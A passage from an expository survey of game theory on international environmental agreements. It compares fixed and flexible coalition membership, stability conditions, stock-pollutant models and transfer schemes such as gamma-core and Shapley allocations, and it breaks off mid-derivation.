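# Fixed and flexible membership in dynamic cooperative games: when can a coalition of everyone last?

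## Coalitions, stability and time: the ideas needed

Game theory studies decisions in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others choose. In some games, players can form a coalition, a group whose members act for their joint benefit. The grand coalition contains every player. A game is dynamic when today's actions change the situation the players will face later. Most of the examples involve pollution. Greenhouse gases accumulate in the atmosphere, the accumulated stock harms every country, and each country would rather the others cut emissions. Economists call treaties on such problems international environmental agreements, and much of their research on them is about how many countries will join and whether they will stay.

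Countries choose whether to stay in a climate treaty, and some leave and later return. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 committed 37 countries to reducing their emissions, but once it had been in force for a country for three years, that country could give written notice and leave a year later. Canada gave notice on 15 December 2011 and ceased to be a party on 15 December 2012 (UNFCCC, 2014). Its environment minister, Peter Kent, argued that a treaty with no commitments from the United States and China would not work (IISD, 2011). The United States left the Paris Agreement of 2015 under the first Trump administration, rejoined on 19 February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

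Many models of these treaties assume fixed membership, where each player decides once, at the start, whether to join, and its status never changes. In Rubio and Casino (2005), *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements with a stock pollutant*, for example, countries make this decision at the outset and then choose their emissions over time. Under flexible membership, players can join or leave at later dates, usually at the start of each period. Rubio and Ulph, in *An Infinite-Horizon Model of Dynamic Membership of International Environmental Agreements*, draw this contrast, using the word "variable" for flexible. They point out that countries in a fixed-membership model may change how much they emit as pollution builds up, but the build-up cannot change who belongs.

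One can also see the two assumptions as opposite extremes of how long a decision binds. *The Effects of the Length of the Period of Commitment* (Nkuiya, 2012) treats fixed membership as an infinite commitment period and the usual flexible model as a commitment period of one unit of time. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) goes further and lets countries join or leave at any instant.

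With fixed membership, the only difficulty for the grand coalition is getting everyone to sign, because a coalition that forms lasts by assumption. With flexible membership, it must also hold together at every later date when a member could leave.

### Members, outsiders and two conditions

The players inside a coalition, called members, choose their actions to maximise the sum of their payoffs. An outsider maximises only its own payoff. The standard test of whether a coalition will hold together comes from the economics of cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) studies a group of firms that restricts output to keep the price up while the remaining firms sell as much as they like at that price.

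The firms outside such a cartel always earn more than the firms inside, since they enjoy the high price without restricting their output. Earlier writers, including George Stigler, had inferred that the members would leave. D'Aspremont and his co-authors thought this inference incomplete, because a firm that leaves makes the cartel smaller, and the smaller cartel sets a lower price, which the departing firm also receives. A member should therefore compare its current earnings with what it would earn as an outsider after leaving, which may be much less than outsiders earn today.

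Write M(m) for the payoff of a member when the coalition has m members, and O(m) for the payoff of an outsider facing a coalition of that size. The test has two parts:

- Internal stability: O(m − 1) ≤ M(m). No member gains by leaving.
- External stability: M(m + 1) ≤ O(m). No outsider gains by joining.

A coalition is stable if no single member would gain by leaving and no single outsider would gain by joining. The grand coalition has no outsiders, so it is stable if no single member would gain by leaving.

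d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that with a finite number of identical firms some stable cartel always exists. The proof is a simple search. Start with a cartel of one firm and ask whether another firm would gain by joining. If so, add it, and ask again. Each cartel reached in this way is internally stable, because the last firm to enter gained by entering, and the search must end, at the latest when every firm is in. Nothing in the argument says that the cartel will be large. In the example they worked out, with a straight-line demand curve and quadratic costs, the only stable size is three whenever the industry has at least four firms.

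Both conditions depend on an assumption about how the others respond. In this version of the test, the remaining members stay together and choose the best policy for their smaller group. In other models, the whole coalition collapses after an exit, or the first departure may lead to more. These assumptions lead to quite different conclusions about stability, even with the same payoffs.

### Why at most three countries stay

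Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, gives a version of the treaty problem simple enough to solve by hand. It has one period and n identical countries. Without a treaty, each country picks the emission level that balances its own benefit from using energy against the damage its emissions cause it. Let x be a country's abatement, or how far it cuts emissions below that level.

Abating x units costs a country b·x²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. This cost is the country's loss from giving up energy minus its own benefit from the cleaner environment. Each unit of abatement also gives every *other* country a benefit of c. Relative to having no treaty, a country's payoff is therefore c times the total abatement of the others, minus b·x²/2.

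An outsider gets nothing from its own abatement and pays for it, so it abates 0 whatever the coalition does.

Members add up their payoffs before they decide. In a coalition of m countries, one more unit of abatement by one member brings c to each of its m − 1 partners, a joint benefit of (m − 1)c. The last unit costs b·x. The coalition keeps cutting until the two are equal, which gives

x = (m − 1)c/b for each member.

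Every new member therefore raises what the treaty asks of all the others, because there is now one more country whose benefit counts.

The payoffs follow by substitution. A member has m − 1 partners, each abating (m − 1)c/b, and it gains c per unit, so it receives (m − 1)²·c²/b. Its own abatement costs exactly half that amount. Measured in units of c²/b, the member's net gain is

M(m) = (m − 1)²/2.

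Now let one member leave while the rest stay together. The m − 1 countries that remain form a smaller coalition, and each of them abates (m − 2)c/b. The leaver pays nothing and gains

O(m − 1) = (m − 1)(m − 2).

Staying is worthwhile if (m − 1)²/2 is at least (m − 1)(m − 2). Dividing both sides by m − 1 gives (m − 1)/2 ≥ m − 2, which holds only if m is at most 3.

| Size of coalition | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving | What a member does |
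|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | stays |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | is indifferent |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6 | leaves |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | leaves |
| 10 | 40.5 | 72 | leaves |

A country that leaves a coalition of m members saves (m − 1)²/2 on its own abatement. It loses m − 1, because each of the other m − 1 members now abates one unit less (in units of c/b). The saving grows with the square of the coalition's size and the loss only in proportion to it, so beyond three members the saving exceeds the loss by a widening margin.

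External stability rules out a coalition of one. An outsider facing a coalition of m members gets m(m − 1), and would get m²/2 by joining, so it strictly prefers to join only when m is 1. Coalitions of two and three are therefore both stable, and an outsider facing a coalition of two is indifferent about joining. Harstad also counts the empty coalition as an equilibrium, since a country that signs a treaty alone behaves as it did before.

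Every country still does better in the grand coalition than with no treaty. With ten countries, each gets 40.5 in the grand coalition and 0 without a treaty, so all ten would vote for full cooperation over none. But any one of them would get 72 by staying out while the other nine carried on. If only three countries are members, they and the seven outsiders gain 48 in total, about 12 per cent of the 405 gained under full cooperation. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, give the formula for any number of countries. With a hundred countries, the share falls to roughly a tenth of one per cent.

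The stability condition does not depend on b or c. If pollution does twice the damage, each member abates twice as much, and the payoffs from staying and from leaving both rise fourfold. Neither greater damage nor a lower cost parameter therefore enlarges the stable coalition. The limit of three does depend on the shape of the marginal cost curve. Karp and Simon show that it drops to two if marginal cost rises at an increasing rate, while a curve that flattens at the right point can support a stable coalition of any size, up to all the countries.

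The calculation leaves out a second temptation, which is to sign, let the other members abate as agreed, and then not abate. In a coalition of three, a member that complies gets 2, one that leaves openly gets 2, and one that cheats gets 4, because its partners have not yet reacted. Harstad concludes that compliance can be harder to secure than participation. Like much of the literature, Rubio and Ulph assume that members do what the coalition decides, and they call the lack of an explanation for this a serious limitation of their analysis. Internal stability means only that no member gains by leaving openly, so a member of a stable coalition may still gain by staying and cheating.

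### A stock of pollution and the value of the future

Time enters the game through a stock of pollution that carries over from one period to the next. Let z be the stock at the start of a period, Q the total emissions of all countries during it, and ρ the share of the old stock that remains after natural decay. The stock at the start of the next period is ρz + Q. Economists call a game with such a stock a difference game if time is divided into periods and a differential game if time is continuous.

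Countries also weigh later payoffs less than present ones. A payoff one period ahead has weight δ, the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1; a payoff two periods ahead has weight δ², and so on. Suppose first that every unit of the stock does the same damage, c, in each period. A unit emitted now does c of damage at once, then ρc in the next period, which counts as δρc today, and so on, for a total of c/(1 − δρ). With δ = 0.95 and ρ = 0.9, that is about 6.9 times the damage of a single period. Each period is then the static problem with a larger c. Since c cancels out of the stability condition, the limit of three should still hold, and Harstad finds that it does in a dynamic model with constant damage and agreements of a given length.

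The shortcut fails when a unit of pollution does more harm the more of it there already is, as Rubio and Ulph assume. What a cut is worth today then depends on the stock it will meet later, and so on what every country will do from now on. The usual way to handle this is a value function, V(z): the present value of a country's current and future payoffs when the stock is z. It satisfies a condition known as the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For a country that acts alone,

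V(z) = max over q of [ π(q, z) + δ·V(ρz + q + R) ],

where q is the country's own emissions, R is the emissions of all the others, and π(q, z) is its payoff in the current period. In words: the value of starting from today's stock is the best available total of today's payoff and the discounted value of starting from tomorrow's stock. A plan for the entire future shrinks to one decision at a time.

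V appears on both sides of the equation, so in practice one guesses a form for V, substitutes it and checks whether the two sides can match for every z. Rubio and Ulph guess a quadratic function of the stock and find its three coefficients by matching the constant, the term in z and the term in z².

A coalition adds a second equation. Each outsider solves its own, while the coalition chooses the emissions of all its members at once to maximise the sum of their values. Payoffs now depend on the stock as well as on the number of members, and the internal stability condition becomes

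O(m − 1, z) ≤ M(m, z).

Nkuiya writes the test in this form and applies it at the start of every commitment period. A fixed-membership model applies it once, at the initial stock, so the modeller never has to check whether the same m would pass at a later stock.

### Plans and rules

A country can decide its future emissions in two ways. An open-loop strategy fixes a player's actions in advance as a function of time, such as a set number of tonnes for each year. A feedback strategy is a rule that sets the action from the current state, such as emitting fewer tonnes when the stock of pollution is higher. The two lead to the same result for a single decision-maker who faces no uncertainty, but not in a game, because a player who knows that the others will respond to the stock has a reason to influence it.

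de Zeeuw (2024), in *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications*, solves a pollution game in which the difference is plain. Under feedback rules, a country that emits one more unit can expect the others to see the higher stock and cut back, so that part of its extra pollution disappears at their expense. Every country reasons in this way, and all of them emit more. An illustrative case gives a sense of the size. Take two countries, a discount rate of 5 per cent and natural decay of 10 per cent, and let each country gain y − y²/2 from emissions y and lose 0.005·z² from a stock z. By de Zeeuw's formulas the stock settles at about 5.5 if the two cooperate, 8.6 if they follow open-loop plans and 9.5 if they follow linear feedback rules. (Non-linear rules can do better, and come close to the cooperative stock when the players are patient.)

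Most economists still find feedback strategies more believable, despite the worse outcome, because a government that can see the stock of pollution will probably take it into account before acting.

### Two tests of whether a plan will hold

Time consistency requires that players would still accept an equilibrium plan if they reconsidered it later, provided that everything had gone as planned. The stricter condition of subgame perfection requires the strategies to remain an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points nobody expected it to reach.

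A small game in de Zeeuw shows the difference between the two. Two players each choose 0 or 1 in each of two stages, and each wants to keep its own costs down. Their first choices determine which of three games they play in the second stage. If both commit to plans in advance, in one equilibrium player 1 chooses 1 both times and player 2 chooses 0 both times, with total costs of 3 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. Neither player wants to change its choice when the second stage arrives, so the plan is time-consistent.

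If player 1 instead chooses 0 in the first stage, the game moves to a different second stage, where player 2 does better by dropping its plan and choosing 1. Player 1's total cost is then 2 instead of 3, so a player 1 who foresees this switch will deviate in the first stage. The original plan held only because player 2 had promised to choose 0 even when it would prefer 1. When both players are free to reconsider in every second-stage game, the equilibrium costs are 4 and 4, and both players are worse off because they cannot commit.

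Fershtman (1988), in *Fixed Rules and Decision Rules*, explains that in games with a leader and a follower, subgame perfection implies time consistency, but a time-consistent plan need not be subgame perfect. The two properties can differ when there are state variables, such as a stock, because each date then has many possible situations and the planned path passes through only one of them. If nothing carries over between periods and the players' rules ignore past behaviour, each date has only one possible situation and the two properties coincide.

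### Passing for emissions, failing for membership

Coalition models contain two kinds of decision: how much to emit and whether to belong. In a fixed-membership model with feedback rules for emissions, no country would want to change its emissions at any stock, given who the members are, so the emissions are subgame perfect. With open-loop plans, the emissions may be only time-consistent. In both versions, countries decide on membership only once, so there is no later membership decision to which either test could apply. The equilibrium is valid for the game as written, but a difficulty arises when the model allows countries to leave, as a real treaty does.

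The following numerical example extends to two periods a case that Karp and Simon discuss, originally from Scott Barrett's work on treaties, in which each country can abate one unit at a constant cost. Abating a unit costs 10 in either period. It benefits every country, including the one that abates, by 4 in the first period and by 9 in the second, when a larger stock has made pollution more harmful. For simplicity, the example takes that rise as given and ignores discounting. No country abates alone, since both benefits are less than 10. A coalition abates when its members' combined benefit is at least 10 per unit.

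Under fixed membership, three countries form a stable coalition. Each member gets 3·4 − 10 = 2 in the first period and 3·9 − 10 = 17 in the second, for a total of 19. If one of them stays out from the start, the other two will not abate in the first period, because 2·4 is less than 10. They will abate in the second, giving the outsider 2·9 = 18. This is less than the 19 it would get as a member, so it joins. A fourth country would get 32 by joining and 39 by staying out, so it stays out.

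If the same three countries reconsider their membership when the second period begins, a member that stays gets 17 and one that leaves gets 18, because the remaining two will abate without it. One country therefore leaves, even though the stock is at the level everyone forecast and abating is still the best policy for the three members together. The emissions would pass both tests, but the membership fails even the weaker one, time consistency along the planned path. The third country stayed in the coalition in the first period because the other two would have done nothing without it, and that reason no longer applies in the second.

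A coalition can also hold at every stock along the planned path and still fail subgame perfection. Suppose each country prefers to stay in a treaty at every stock the parties forecast, but one country then pollutes far more than planned or leaves unexpectedly. The others now face a stock or a list of members for which the treaty has no terms, and some of them may want to leave too. If the first country would gain from this chain of events, it has a reason to start it on purpose, just as player 1 did in de Zeeuw's game.

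## Joining once, and what happens if the talks are reopened

In the fixed-membership game of Rubio and Casino, N identical countries share a stock of pollution. Each country decides at the initial date whether to sign a treaty, and all then emit in continuous time over an infinite horizon. Calvo and Rubio (2013), in *Dynamic Models of International Environmental Agreements*, classify such treaties as "cooperation with binding agreements".

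After the signing, the coalition acts as one player against each of the outsiders. As Nkuiya explains, each outsider treats everyone else's emissions as settled when it chooses its own, and the members treat the outsiders' emissions as settled. Write B(q) for the benefit a country gets from emitting q, D(z) for the damage it suffers from a stock z, and r for the discount rate. An outsider then maximises

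∫ e^(−rt) · [B(q) − D(z)] dt, from today to infinity,

and a coalition of m countries maximises the sum of m such integrals.

One solves the game backwards. For each possible coalition size m, one works out the emissions that follow from the initial stock z0 and the resulting payoffs, M(m, z0) for a member and O(m, z0) for an outsider. One then applies the internal and external stability tests once to these payoffs. A country thinking of staying out therefore compares its payoff over the entire future as a member with its payoff over the entire future as an outsider. If it stays out, the other m − 1 members know this before anyone emits anything, and they plan for a smaller coalition.

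In Rubio and Casino's numerical simulation, the only stable coalition has two members, whether countries follow open-loop plans or feedback rules, and however large the gains from cooperation. Rubio (2001), in *International Cooperation in Pollution Control*, had already found the same limit in a one-period version, including when the coalition moves first and the outsiders react. His feedback result for the dynamic game covers only linear rules, so it doesn't establish what the more cooperative non-linear rules could support.

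### Why two and not three

In Harstad's one-period example, every unit of pollution did the same harm, and the coalition could have three members, with the third exactly indifferent about joining. Rubio's countries have quadratic net benefits. A small static game in which each extra unit of pollution does more harm than the last shows how this can keep the third country from joining.

Take five countries. Each gains 10q − q²/2 from emitting q and loses 0.005·Q² from total emissions Q. An outsider emits until its marginal gain, 10 − q, equals the marginal harm to itself, 0.01·Q. A member of a coalition of m counts the harm to all m, so it stops where 10 − q = 0.01·m·Q. Adding up the five countries' emissions gives

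Q = 50 / (1 + 0.01·(m² + 5 − m)),

and the payoffs follow.

| Size of coalition | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving | What a member does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.65 | 38.55 | stays |
| 3 | 38.94 | 38.97 | leaves |
| 4 | 39.41 | 39.75 | leaves |
| 5 | 40.00 | 40.78 | leaves |

When a country leaves, total pollution rises, and each additional unit does more harm. The other countries, members and outsiders alike, therefore emit a little less than they would if the harm per unit had stayed the same, which reduces the leaver's loss. The effect is small, but it is enough to make a member leave if it was exactly indifferent between staying and leaving.

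### Treaties that need a minimum number

A minimum participation clause cancels the treaty unless enough countries sign. It works by changing what a country expects if it stays out.

Suppose the treaty in the example needs all five signatures. A country that refuses no longer gets 40.78 while the other four carry on. The treaty fails and it gets 38.55, the payoff with no coalition at all. Since signing brings 40.00, it signs. If the clause asks for four, each of the four prefers 39.41 to 38.55, while the fifth country prefers 40.78 outside to 40.00 inside. Rubio and Casino find the same pattern in their dynamic game: the stable coalition has exactly as many members as the clause demands. A clause that demands everyone therefore produces the grand coalition, which then lasts because nobody can leave. (If the clause asks for three or more and no country expects the others to sign, a single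 signature changes nothing, so a treaty that nobody signs is also an equilibrium.)

A clause set at N writes into the treaty the assumption that any deviation destroys the whole agreement. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* that cooperative game theory, a different branch of the subject, uses this assumption to reach agreements among all countries.

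If one of the five countries drops out, the remaining four would rather waive the clause than walk away, because they get 39.41 each by going ahead without the fifth and 38.55 each by walking away. A country that foresees this will drop out. The clause works in the fixed-membership game because the countries cannot reconsider it.

Participation clauses in real treaties usually govern how the treaty starts. According to the United Nations, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by at least 55 parties, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It came into force on 16 February 2005, and it remained in force for the other parties when Canada withdrew seven years later.

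Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, add an earlier stage in which the countries themselves choose the minimum number of signatories. In equilibrium they choose a minimum that binds, and only some of them form a coalition. Even countries that do not intend to sign can agree to such a rule. The static example suggests that this is because they can benefit from the treaty without joining it. With a minimum of four, the outsider gets 40.78, compared with 38.55 without a treaty.

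*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) tests experimentally a game in which theory predicts that players will vote to set the minimum coalition size at the efficient level, and that a coalition of that size will then form. This minimum participation rule worked very well when efficiency required every player to join. When it required only some of them, players often deliberately blocked profitable coalitions, possibly because they thought it unfair that others could free ride.

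### A coalition that shares its research bill

Because the stable size is two at every pollution stock, reopening the talks would change little. Studying whether membership changes with pollution requires a model in which larger coalitions are sometimes stable. Wagener and de Zeeuw (2011) fit this requirement in *The Size of Stable International Environmental Agreements* by letting members split the cost of developing clean technology, which gives them a second reason to join.

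Their notation differs a little from that used so far. The stock is s, the coalition has k members out of n countries, and ρ is now the discount rate. They also work with costs, so lower is better. At each moment a member bears

½s² + ½a0² + c/k,

and an outsider bears

½s² + ½a1² + c.

The terms in each line are the damage from the stock, the cost of the country's own abatement (a0 for a member, a1 for an outsider) and the cost of research. An outsider pays the full research cost c, and a member pays c/k. Each country wants to minimise the discounted total of these costs over an infinite future.

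Without abatement each country emits E. One unit of abatement cuts emissions by γ, the effectiveness of the technology, and the stock decays naturally at rate β. It therefore changes at the rate

ds/dt = nE − βs − kγ·a0 − (n − k)γ·a1.

Now hold k fixed and let C0(k, s) be the total discounted cost to a member when the stock is s, and C1(k, s) the cost to an outsider. These are the value functions of the game. In continuous time the Bellman equation for a member becomes

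ρ·C0 = min over a0 of [ ½s² + ½a0² + c/k + C0′·ds/dt ],

where C0′ is the increase in a member's total cost from one more unit of stock. The outsider's equation has the same form.

Each country abates until the marginal cost of abatement equals the saving from a lower stock. For a member, the marginal cost is a0. Because all k members abate together, one more unit from each lowers the stock by kγ, and each unit removed from the stock saves a member C0′. Hence a0 = kγ·C0′, while an outsider, acting alone, sets a1 = γ·C1′. Wagener and de Zeeuw look for linear feedback rules, in which abatement is a constant plus a multiple of s. Under such rules C0′ and C1′ are linear in s, so each value function is quadratic and has three coefficients to find.

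For the grand coalition one can do this by hand. Their first case has n = 5, β = 0, ρ = 0.03, γ = 0.004 and c = 20,000. (The paper lists emissions of 5 for each country, but its results follow from its equations only if 5 is the total for all five, so the calculations here use nE = 5.) Write C0(5, s) = X + As + ½Bs² and substitute. Matching the terms in s², in s and the constants gives

- 0.03·B = 1 − 0.0004·B², so B = 25;
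- 0.03·A = 5B − 0.0004·AB, so A = 3,125;
- 0.03·X = 5A − 0.0002·A² + 4,000, so X is about 589,000.

Each member's abatement is then 62.5 + 0.5·s. The stock grows at the rate 3.75 − 0.01·s and settles at 375. When there are outsiders, the members' and outsiders' coefficients depend on each other, so Wagener and de Zeeuw solved for them together by computer.

Finally they test each size. Start with k = n and lower k one step at a time until

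C0(k, s) < C1(k − 1, s),

which is internal stability written in costs. Because the search comes down from above, the next larger coalition has just failed the test, so no outsider wants to join either.

### Why the stable size depends on the stock

When a member leaves a coalition of five, its research bill rises from 4,000 to 20,000. This penalty of 16,000 is the same whatever the stock of pollution. The leaver saves on abatement but suffers extra damage from the weaker treaty. The net saving, which is the abatement saving minus that damage, grows with the stock because members abate more when there is more pollution. The table below gives the net saving, calculated from the model's equations, as a constant amount per unit of time.

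| Stock | Saving from leaving a coalition of five (penalty 16,000) | Saving from leaving four (penalty 15,000) | Saving from leaving three (penalty 13,333) | Largest stable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,500 | 2,100 | 500 | 5 |
| 200 | 8,600 | 4,900 | 1,100 | 5 |
| 500 | 21,400 | 11,800 | 2,400 | 4 |
| 700 | 33,300 | 18,200 | 3,600 | 3 |

All five countries stay together up to a stock of about 390, four of them up to about 605, and three above that. If research costs nothing, there is no penalty, the savings in the table are all positive, and the stable size falls back to two.

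Delay therefore leads to a smaller coalition and a higher stock. If the countries negotiate when the stock is 380, all five sign and the stock settles at 375. If they wait until it is 400, only four sign and it settles at about 564. If they wait until it is above 605, only three sign and it moves toward about 890. Wagener and de Zeeuw conclude that countries should act early, partly because the stock is still low and partly because a large coalition is still possible.

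The research cost c is a continuing charge, which an outsider must pay in full for as long as it stays out. If countries instead paid for the technology once, at the beginning, a member would already own it when the talks reopened. It could then leave without any research penalty, so the argument for a large coalition would no longer hold.

### Reopening the talks

So far each country has joined or stayed out for good. Suppose now that the countries meet again regularly and apply the same test at whatever stock they have reached. In the first case, membership would not change, because the stock that each coalition settles at (375, 564 or 890) lies inside the range where that coalition is stable.

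Wagener and de Zeeuw then switch to a cheap, ineffective technology, with γ = 0.002 and c = 5,000. At a very low stock all five countries sign, but they cannot keep pollution low, and the research penalty for leaving is only 4,000. By the model's equations, the grand coalition fails once the stock passes about 190. Four members remain until the stock reaches about 450, three until about 2,500, and two beyond that.

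With an expensive and effective technology (γ = 0.01 and c = 40,000), membership grows instead. When the pollution stock starts very high, only three countries sign at first. With this technology, even three can reduce the stock, and as it falls, members have to abate less. A fourth country joins when the stock reaches about 720, and the fifth joins at about 630.

| Effectiveness and research cost | Starting stock | Members over time if talks reopen | Final stock if the first coalition is fixed | Final stock if talks reopen |
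|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004; 20,000 | 0 | 5 throughout | 375 | 375 |
| 0.002; 5,000 | 0 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 1,500 | about 5,450 |
| 0.01; 40,000 | 800 | 3, 4, 5 | about 160 | 60 |

So fixed membership supports more cooperation than flexible membership only in some cases. When the technology is cheap, it holds together a grand coalition that would otherwise break up, but when the technology is expensive, it keeps out two countries that would have joined later.

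In all three cases the countries follow feedback rules for emissions, which are subgame perfect for a given coalition. But under the cheap technology, the original choice to join is not time-consistent. When the stock reaches 500 along the forecast path, a country that signed at a stock of zero would save about 9,800 per unit of time in abatement and damage by leaving, for a penalty of 4,000.

In the first case, the choice of five members passes that test if the stock starts below 390, because the stock then stays in the range where all five want to remain. The choice is not subgame perfect, however, because an unexpected burst of emissions that pushed the stock to 450 would make each member want to leave, even though the grand coalition's abatement would eventually bring the stock back to 375.

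### Countries that do not look ahead

Wagener and de Zeeuw themselves raise the main objection to this exercise, which is that the countries in their model renegotiate regularly but never expect to. Each time they meet, they compare C0 and C1, wrongly assuming that the coalition they form will last forever.

Under the cheap technology, the mistake is large. A country signs at a stock of zero because membership appears to cost about 762,000 in present value, compared with about 836,000 for staying out. The membership figure is based on five countries abating forever and the stock levelling off at 1,500, but when the talks are reopened, the stock rises to 5,450. The figure for staying out is also wrong, because it is based on the other four countries staying together. A country that foresaw all this might still sign, but we can't tell from these two figures. The successive coalitions of five,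 four, three and two are also not a prediction of what far-sighted countries would do.

If the countries looked ahead, it would also matter which one leaves. All five are identical, but when the coalition first shrinks, the country that leaves does better than the four that stay, so each would like to be the one that leaves. The model gives the size of the coalition at each stock but has no rule for choosing its members. Rubio and Ulph had dealt with this by drawing the members at random each period, so that every country has the same expected future. Wagener and de Zeeuw left out the lottery and listed the "time-inconsistency in the model" among the problems they still wanted to solve.

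## Transfers that keep everyone in

In the models so far, countries do not pay each other. A country joins if its own gains from membership exceed its own costs, so a treaty that benefits the group as a whole can fail because one country loses by it. Cooperative game theorists instead start with the grand coalition, which produces the largest total payoff, and look for ways to divide that total so that no country or group of countries would do better by leaving. In a dynamic game, the division must also meet this condition at every later date.

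### What a leaver can expect

Applying the test requires knowing how much each possible group could get by itself. This amount is called the group's worth, and the game's characteristic function lists the worth of every group.

*Cores of games with positive externalities* (Chander, 2010) discusses an example by the economist Eric Maskin. Three players, a, b and c, can provide a public good if at least two of them cooperate. All three together get 24. As pairs, a and b get 12 in total, a and c get 13, and b and c get 14. The player left out of a pair contributes nothing and gets 9. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets 0.

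The core is the set of divisions that give every group at least its worth. Here the worth of each pair is clear, but the worth of a single player depends on what the other two do. A player who leaves gets 9 if the other two carry on and 0 if they give up.

In the 1990s, Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens proposed assuming that when a group leaves, its members act together and everyone else acts alone. Under this assumption, now called the gamma assumption, a single player is worth 0. The resulting core, called the gamma-core, includes the equal division of 8 each, since every pair gets 16 and could get at most 14 by leaving.

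Suppose instead that the other two stay together when one player leaves. Each player could then get 9 by leaving, so keeping all three in would take 27, but there is only 24 to divide. Transfers cannot solve this problem, because they only redistribute the total. Harstad's ten countries have the same problem. The grand coalition produces 405 in total, but each country could get 72 by leaving while the other nine carried on, so keeping all ten in would take 720. Under the gamma assumption, however, a single leaver gets 0, because nobody abates alone, and even nine countries leaving together would get only 32 each instead of the 40.5 each gets by staying.

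Older versions of the core assume that the players outside a group do whatever hurts it most. Chander objects that this makes the core too large. In a market with two firms, for example, it contains every division of the maximum joint profit that leaves neither firm with a loss. The gamma assumption is that each outsider acts alone in its own interest. Chander (2003), in *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation*, explains that he and Tulkens originally justified this by assuming that a departing group expects the worst. A group that leaves a pollution treaty benefits from any cooperation among the rest, so the worst it can face is for all of them to act alone.

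The core often contains many divisions. The Shapley value is a single division that gives each player its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could arrive. A player's contribution is the amount its arrival adds to the worth of those already present. Player a arrives first in two of the six possible orders and adds 0. It adds 12 if it arrives second after b, and 13 if it arrives second after c. In the other two orders it arrives last and adds 10, raising the total from 14 to 24. The average is 45/6 = 7.5. The same calculation gives 8 to b and 8.5 to c. In this example the Shapley value lies in the gamma-core, but in other games it can fall outside the core.

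### A transfer for every period

*Transfers to sustain dynamic core-theoretic cooperation in international stock pollutant control* (Germain, Toint and colleagues, 2003) applies the gamma assumption to a stock of pollution. The countries in the model differ and can reconsider the treaty in every period. Each country bears the cost of limiting its emissions and the damage from the stock, and wants to keep the discounted total low.

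The calculation begins with the last period, T. For any stock z that the countries might inherit, let W_i be country i's cost if all of them cooperate and N_i its cost if each acts alone. Cooperation lowers the total cost by some amount S, but an individual country may still find that W_i is larger than N_i. The transfers therefore adjust every country's final cost to

N_i − μ_i·S,

where the shares μ_i are positive and add up to 1. Each country bears what it would have borne without cooperation, less a share of the saving. The final costs add up to the total cost of cooperation, so the countries need no outside money.

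Now go back one period. The countries know that whatever stock they leave behind, the transfers will make it worthwhile for all of them to cooperate in period T. If the talks break down in period T − 1, they therefore expect each country to act alone for that period only and cooperation to resume in the next. Country i's cost after such a breakdown is

V_i = min over its own emissions of [cost of limiting emissions + damage + δ·(its final cost in period T, after transfers)].

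V_i now takes the place of N_i, the same formula gives the transfers for period T − 1, and one repeats the step back to the first period. (With an infinite horizon there is no last period to start from, so Germain and his co-authors look for a solution that depends only on the stock and not on the date.)

Unlike the countries in Wagener and de Zeeuw's model, which never expected to renegotiate, these countries correctly expect to do so in every period. The transfers also work at any inherited stock, so an unexpected burst of emissions changes the size of the transfers but gives no country a reason to refuse. Rubio and Ulph point out that the grand coalition lasts here because of how the transfers are designed, whereas a fixed-membership model assumes that it lasts.

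Any positive shares μ_i will satisfy each country on its own. To satisfy groups of countries as well, Germain and colleagues choose particular shares. They reimburse each country for the extra abatement that cooperation requires of it, then divide the total cost of that abatement among the countries in proportion to the present and future damage that one more unit of pollution would do to each. They prove that the result lies in the gamma-core in every period if each unit of pollution does the same damage. If damage per unit rises with the stock, the proof needs further conditions, one of which is that a breakaway group spends at least as much on abatement as its members would if every country acted alone. They think exceptions are unlikely, because such a group always emits less in total than its members would separately.

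They tried the method on a simple climate model with three regions and ten-year periods. The table gives the results for the 1990s in billions of 1990 US dollars. Gains are relative to a breakdown lasting one decade.

| Region | Gain from cooperating before transfers | Transfer | Gain after transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialised countries | 41.63 | pays 10.34 | 31.30 |
| China | −12.76 | receives 17.25 | 4.48 |
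| Rest of the world | 51.65 | pays 6.91 | 44.73 |

Without transfers, China would lose by cooperating in every decade of the century, mainly because the efficient plan requires it to make large cuts. With transfers, all three regions gain in every decade. The industrialised countries pay for all the transfers, and from the 2060s the rest of the world also receives a small amount.

Germain and colleagues also calculated what the regions would pay if they negotiated once, at the start, and followed open-loop plans. China would then receive about 240 billion dollars, compared with about 222 billion in total when the talks reopen every decade. Two effects push the transfers in opposite directions, and which is larger depends on the case. Countries that respond to the stock pollute more when they don't cooperate, which raises the transfers needed. But countries lose less from a breakdown that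 lasts one period than from a permanent one, which brings the fallback closer to cooperation and reduces the transfers.

The method shows that every country would gain by cooperating, and Germain and his co-authors assume that this gain is enough to make each country cooperate. They leave for later work the question of what happens if a country deviates anyway.

### Paying out a promise over time

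*Time-consistent Shapley value allocation of pollution cost reduction* (Petrosjan and Zaccour, 2003) uses the Shapley value to divide the costs among countries in continuous time. Each country's Shapley value is a single present value, which many payment schedules could deliver. Some of those schedules give countries a reason to reopen the agreement later.

Suppose the players agree to divide the gains by a fixed principle, such as the Shapley value, and to keep to that principle at every later date. Let φ(t) be what it gives to a particular player at time t: the present value, at that time, of everything the player should receive from then on along the cooperative path. Let β(t) be the rate at which the player is to receive its payoff. Over a short time h the player collects β(t)·h and still holds a promise worth φ(t + h), which counts at time t as (1 − rh)·φ(t + h), where r is the discount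 rate. The two must add up to the current promise:

φ(t) = β(t)·h + (1 − rh)·φ(t + h).

Rearranging and dividing by h gives

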